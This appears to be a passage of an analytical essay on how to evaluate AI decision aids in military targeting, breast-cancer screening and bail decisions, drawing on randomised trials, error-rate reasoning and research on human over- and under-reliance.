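Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel haven't joined the treaty, though the American military has its own policy of reviewing weapons. A lawyer reviewing a system like Lavender, as the magazines describe it, could ask whom the developers had labelled as combatants, which cut-off the army would use, and what the 90 per cent accuracy figure measured. The lawyer could then approve the system only for certain uses, such as suggesting names for full investigation.

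Such a review happens before anyone uses the system, so it can't show how officers will treat the outputs when their commanders want more targets. Lowering the cut-off or retraining the system could also make the approval meaningless. And a government may decide that a system needs no review, on the grounds that a database is not a weapon.

Field tests can show how well a system recognises tanks in fog or under camouflage nets, but they are much less informative about people. An army can fill a mock village with actors and find out whether a system distinguishes a rifle from a broom, but the actors playing militants don't belong to any armed group. They behave as the organisers think militants behave, so the test measures how far the system agrees with the organisers. An army could get somewhat better evidence from prisoners by comparing their scores from before capture with what it later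 learned about them. But soldiers don't capture people at random, so this sample is unrepresentative, like a bank's record of the borrowers it accepted.

Investigations after strikes come closest to checking the truth. Investigators can compare names with lists of the dead, talk to neighbours and employers, and examine what the missile hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

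The army would have to choose which strikes to investigate at random to produce an error rate. The IDF says it examines "exceptional incidents", but a strike that kills a man alone in a car is less likely to attract attention than one that hits a school full of children. Suppose investigators examined 300 strikes chosen at random from 13,000 and found that 6 had hit the wrong target. The best estimate for the whole campaign would be 260 wrong targets, and the true number would probably lie between about 100 and 560. This range is wide, but it would be far better evidence than a list of scandals. Investigators would still be unable to establish whether some people were combatants, particularly where families are afraid to say that a relative was a fighter. The army should report those cases separately, because counting them all as combatants would hide mistakes.

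### Sparing civilians and setting limits

The best argument for AI in targeting is that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could be more careful than soldiers in some situations, partly because a machine needn't shoot first to protect itself. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which can kill people and still be safer than human drivers.

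But researchers can compare cars because they count crashes and miles driven, and armies publish nothing similar about mistaken strikes. AI can also increase the number of strikes, whereas automating cars doesn't usually make them drive 13 times as far. If analysts choose 1,000 targets and get 3 per cent wrong, they make 30 mistakes. If AI cuts the error rate to 1 per cent but allows the army to strike 13,000 targets, it makes 130. Albergotti acknowledges this danger. The fighting was still going on nearly nine months after the first strikes on Iran, which weakens the argument that faster strikes save lives overall by shortening a war.

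The ICRC argues for limits that don't depend on settling these numbers. In a 2021 position, it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. It would allow others only within limits, for example against objects that are military by nature, for a short time, in places without civilians, and under human supervision. Its reasons include the danger to civilians and the objection, close to Susienka's, that software shouldn't decide who dies.

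These limits suit the difference between tanks and people. An army can test whether a weapon recognises tanks and can keep it away from towns, but it has no comparable way to show that a weapon recognises combatants. The drawback is that a ban would also exclude a system that spared more civilians than soldiers do, though nobody could identify such a system until armies investigate strikes at random.

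The proposed ban wouldn't cover Lavender or Maven as the two militaries describe them, because people decide on the strikes. But if the reports about Lavender are true, some of those people spent 20 seconds on a decision and checked only that the target was a man.

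## Whether decisions improve when people use these systems

A system's accuracy alone doesn't show whether people make better decisions with it. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name adds almost nothing to a targeting system, and a doctor who distrusts a cancer detector may ignore it even when it is right. Researchers can test whether a system helps by comparing outcomes when people have it and when they don't. One might argue that if outcomes are better with the system, nobody needs separate proof that its outputs correspond to anything real.

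This is a strong argument. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns half of its patients to doctors who use a system and half to doctors who don't, and fewer patients die in the first group. Switching the system off would then lead to more deaths, whatever its outputs mean and whichever features it responds to. London's point about lithium applies directly, because the trial measures what happens to patients rather than whether the outputs agree with labels. The trial also compares the system with what doctors would otherwise do. A system that misses one cancer in five may still be worth using if the present method misses one in four.

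The argument requires researchers to measure a suitable outcome and make a fair comparison. Studies of breast screening come closest to doing both.

### The Swedish screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

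The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years if no other screening is due. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly afterwards. They are a good outcome to count because doctors find them whatever score the system gave.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
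| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly describes this as 12 per cent fewer interval cancers (1.55 divided by 1.76 is 0.88). But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore did not establish the lower interval cancer rate reported in The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

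The researchers designed the trial to show that the new method was no worse than standard reading, within a margin chosen beforehand: the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20, which would rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 per cent or more. The upper end was 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. Among 100,000 women, standard reading would leave about 176 interval cancers, and an 18 per cent increase would mean about 32 more. Whether a health service should tolerate that possibility depends on what it gets in return, which here was a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading at a time when there are too few radiologists.

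The service also found 29 per cent more cancers at screening. The table's figures imply about 338 with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The researchers assigned women at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the additional 65 may be tumours that standard reading would have found at the next screening, when they would have been harder to treat. Some may be overdiagnosed, and those also raise the sensitivity figure. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

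The trial does provide some indirect evidence that the scores track cancer. The 44 per cent cut in reading means that nearly nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two. Radiologists still found more tumours, and they would presumably have found fewer if the scores had been unrelated to cancer. But the trial tested radiologists working with a system, and at least one radiologist read every scan. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

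### A larger study without random assignment

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, reports on PRAIM, a German study more than four times as large. It analysed the scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI system used in the study. The system tags scans that look clearly harmless as normal. If a radiologist sees nothing wrong in a scan that the system scores as highly suspicious, it alerts the radiologist, who has to look again.

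Radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). They recalled about as many women for further tests as before.

However, the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer, so the scans were not randomly assigned. Some preferred it for scans that the software had already tagged as normal, which left a disproportionate share of the cancers in the group without AI. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. To correct for the radiologists' choices, the researchers gave more weight to comparisons between scans with the same AI prediction and the same set of readers, which more than doubled the gap.

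Random assignment would have made the correction unnecessary, but the correction did go in the right direction, because the known bias worked against the system. Two scans with the same tag can still look different to a radiologist, however, and the correction would miss any such difference that affected the choice of viewer. Eisemann and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The gap shrank to 0.8 per cent, as it should have, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a hidden bias could still account for a good part of the result.

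It is also unclear how much the additional cancers mattered. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still inside a milk duct and may never spread. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The study didn't yet have figures for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimate that if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal, which were 57 per cent of the total, screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than standard reading. This is the closest either study comes to testing the system alone, but it is a calculation. Radiologists did read those scans, and in the AI group they found 20 cancers in them.

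### Predicting what better bail decisions would achieve

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known claim that an algorithm could outperform judges. They trained a model on several years of arrests in New York City and simulated jailing the defendants it ranked as riskiest. The city could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means a missed court date, because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

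The simulation required an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, just as banks must estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed a man because of something the records leave out, such as a threat he made in court, in which case the model would underestimate his risk. To check, the researchers started with the defendants lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail to match a stricter judge's jailing rate. This avoids most of the guesswork if the judges receive similar defendants, and the model still did better than the strict judges.

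The simulation also assumes that only missed court dates matter. A judge who releases a single mother despite a high risk that she will miss court may have judged the risk correctly but given more weight to her children. The simulation further assumes that every decision follows the model, whereas real judges see a score and then decide for themselves.

### Giving judges a score at random

Judges who won't let an algorithm decide may still let researchers randomise which cases come with its advice. Researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record, this way in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court official at a bail hearing saw the score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The official then either released the defendant without payment or set cash bail.

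Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show why this design copes with the missing outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half. Without the score, officials release 700 without bail, of whom 140 offend and 560 don't. With it, they release 720, of whom 144 offend and 576 don't. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble if all of them had been released, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both halves. Call it U. The number of people who needlessly faced bail is then

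U − 560 without the score, and U − 576 with it

so the score spared 16 people needless bail, whatever U is. It also led to four more releases that ended in an offence, and the total number of mistakes fell by 12. A bank could run the same experiment by showing its score to loan officers at random. An army that never learns whom it killed could not.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from part of the real trial and found no such improvement. Officials who saw the score agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often, but they made no fewer mistakes. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than letting officials decide without the score, because it would have imposed needless bail on more people. Replacing the official with a large language model would also have been worse.

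The full results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that officials responded to the score. Among defendants with a high new-crime score of five out of six, officials released 45 per cent without bail when they saw the score and 58 per cent when they didn't. But 28 per cent of all defendants were accused of a new offence when officials had the score and 27 per cent when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Time in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

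### Why an accurate score may not help

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations. One is that the score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. The other, which would apply even to an excellent score, is that bail changes the behaviour of few defendants. They estimate that it affects only about 5 per cent, and that the rest would offend, or not, whatever the official decided.

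If the score led officials to set bail for 100 more defendants in every 1,000, and this deterred 5 per cent of those 100 from offending, the number of offenders in every 1,000 would fall from 270 to 265, too small a change for most trials to detect. The court needs to know whose behaviour its decision will change, as with Adam and Ben and the place on the treatment programme, and a risk score doesn't measure this.

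*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups. Some won't offend whether or not they face bail, some will offend either way, some will offend only without bail, and some will offend only because of it, perhaps after losing a job while in jail. A perfect risk score would give the same high number to a defendant whom bail would stop and to one who would offend either way.

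They applied this idea to another randomised trial of the PSA, in four counties in Utah. Judges there were harsher than the score recommended. They set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of cases without the score, and in 46.1 per cent with the score. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to demand bail from someone who would have behaved well, compared with releasing someone who then offends. The greater the relative harm of unnecessary bail, the more the results favour giving judges the score.

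The argument from better outcomes is harder to make in court than in a hospital. Almost everyone agrees that fewer interval cancers are better, and the MASAI researchers could settle on a margin in advance, but people disagree deeply about how many needless weeks in jail one prevented burglary is worth. The studies of court decisions also count arrests and citations as crimes, so any unevenness in policing affects their results.

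### When judges overrule the score

People who want a judge to make the final decision expect her to notice facts that the tool doesn't record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied an American city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendations and were free to ignore them. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

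A judge who releases few people will usually see little misconduct, even if her judgment is poor. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 70 per cent with the lowest scores. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

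The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to facts that the algorithm didn't consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants.

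So only a few judges justify the hope that they will use information the tool leaves out. A city can't easily identify them in advance, because they resembled the weaker judges in age, background, politics and experience, except that the weaker judges had more often worked in law enforcement. The city would have to record each judge's overrides and what happened afterwards.

These findings differ from those in Dane County, where the officials did better than the recommendation, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and an algorithm choose whom to release when both release the same number. In Dane County, the recommendation was harsher than the officials. A score could rank defendants well and still have a cut-off that sends too many of them to jail.

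The wording of the advice also matters. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which some judges received an explicit recommendation as well as a prediction. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases, even though the predictions hadn't changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. One plausible reason is that judges who follow a recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. Elections can also affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon after the vote. The change had little effect on the rate of misconduct by defendants.

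### Relying too much and too little

Doctors also have difficulty knowing when to overrule a system. A doctor is usually said to over-rely on a system when she accepts wrong advice and to under-rely on it when she rejects right advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions confuse two problems: following the system too often and following it in the wrong cases.

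Suppose a system is right about 800 of 1,000 scans and a doctor working alone is right about 700. They are both right about 600 and both wrong about 100. They disagree on the other 300, and the system is right about 200 of those.

| How the doctor settles the 300 disagreements | Scans right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 700 |
| Follows the system in 200, chosen at random | about 767 |
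| Always follows the system | 800 |
| Follows the system exactly when it is right | 900 |

The doctor in the second row follows the system exactly as often as the doctor in the last row, but does worse than the system alone because she can't tell which advice is good. If she can't tell at all, she would do best to follow the system every time. She would then accept 200 wrong recommendations, including 100 where her own judgment was right, which counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. Guo and colleagues note that in many experiments people using a system do worse than the system alone.

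Recent experiments suggest that doctors often can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors training in radiology judged breast-imaging cases with a risk estimate beside them. They chose the right next step in 84.0 per cent of assessments when the estimate was right, and in 67.3 per cent when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. The least experienced trainees did much worse with wrong estimates, while the advanced trainees did about as well with either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes another simulation, in which 223 health professionals benefited greatly from correct advice, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice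 more. This is a problem for the view that users need to know which features a system responds to, at least if busy doctors are supposed to use that knowledge case by case.

Experiments of this kind use far more wrong advice than a good system would give. If advice raises accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong, it would lower average accuracy by 5 points in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but raise it by 8.5 points in a clinic where 5 per cent is wrong. The experiments show that doctors can be misled, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own system is wrong.

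Under-reliance is harder to measure in practice, because there may be no follow-up on advice that doctors reject. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about scans they had judged unsuspicious and accepted 1,077, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers. The 1,156 alerts they dismissed may all have been false alarms, or some may have been cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out through two to three years of follow-up. Dismissing good advice also does more harm as systems improve. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) mentions a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or beat well-trained doctors at diagnosing test cases, and newer models are much stronger.

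### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who relies on a system for years may become worse at working without it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians worried about this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland, that had directly measured this loss of skill.

One study looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths. The study compared examinations done without the software, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The confidence interval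 for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the result may be due to the patients, the season or the workload rather than any change in the doctors. Once a centre has the software, the patients it examines without it may be a different group, perhaps with fewer growths to find. The study would have been much stronger if the centres had chosen at random which doctors got the software and then tested all of them without it. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with such software later performed better colonoscopies by themselves, though the study covered only six doctors.

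Patients don't always suffer when doctors lose a skill. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who runs clinical strategy at an American health system, told a conference that he used to worry about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole surgery and didn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they could fix many of those problems without opening it. Eric Poon of Duke Health was more concerned, saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

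Chehade's comparison works for skills that a doctor needs only when the machine is missing, but less well when the doctor's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Most women in MASAI's AI group had only one radiologist to catch an error by the system. If that radiologist gradually stops examining low-scoring scans carefully, screening becomes riskier than it was in the trial, even though the software is the same.

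### How far a trial's result extends

MASAI supports using one system to replace most second readings by Swedish radiologists. American clinics can infer much less from it, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. The PSA's effects also depend on the place, because its formula is the same everywhere but each jurisdiction turns the scores into recommendations in its own way. The recommendations were harsher than officials' decisions in Dane County and more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah, so a result from one is weak evidence of how the score will affect decisions in the other.

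The software also changes while it is being studied. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three updates to the AI models. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, which delays trial results. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. A hospital that buys such a system now may well get a version that no trial has tested.

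A health service can't repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every update, so it has to judge whether the new version is enough like the old one. This requires evidence that the output still tracks cancer. The service can run both versions on stored scans, have radiologists examine the cases where the versions disagree, and check whether the new version's scores shift when only the scanner changes. Better outcomes can justify relying on a system without such evidence, but only for that same system, used in the same way on the same kind of patient.
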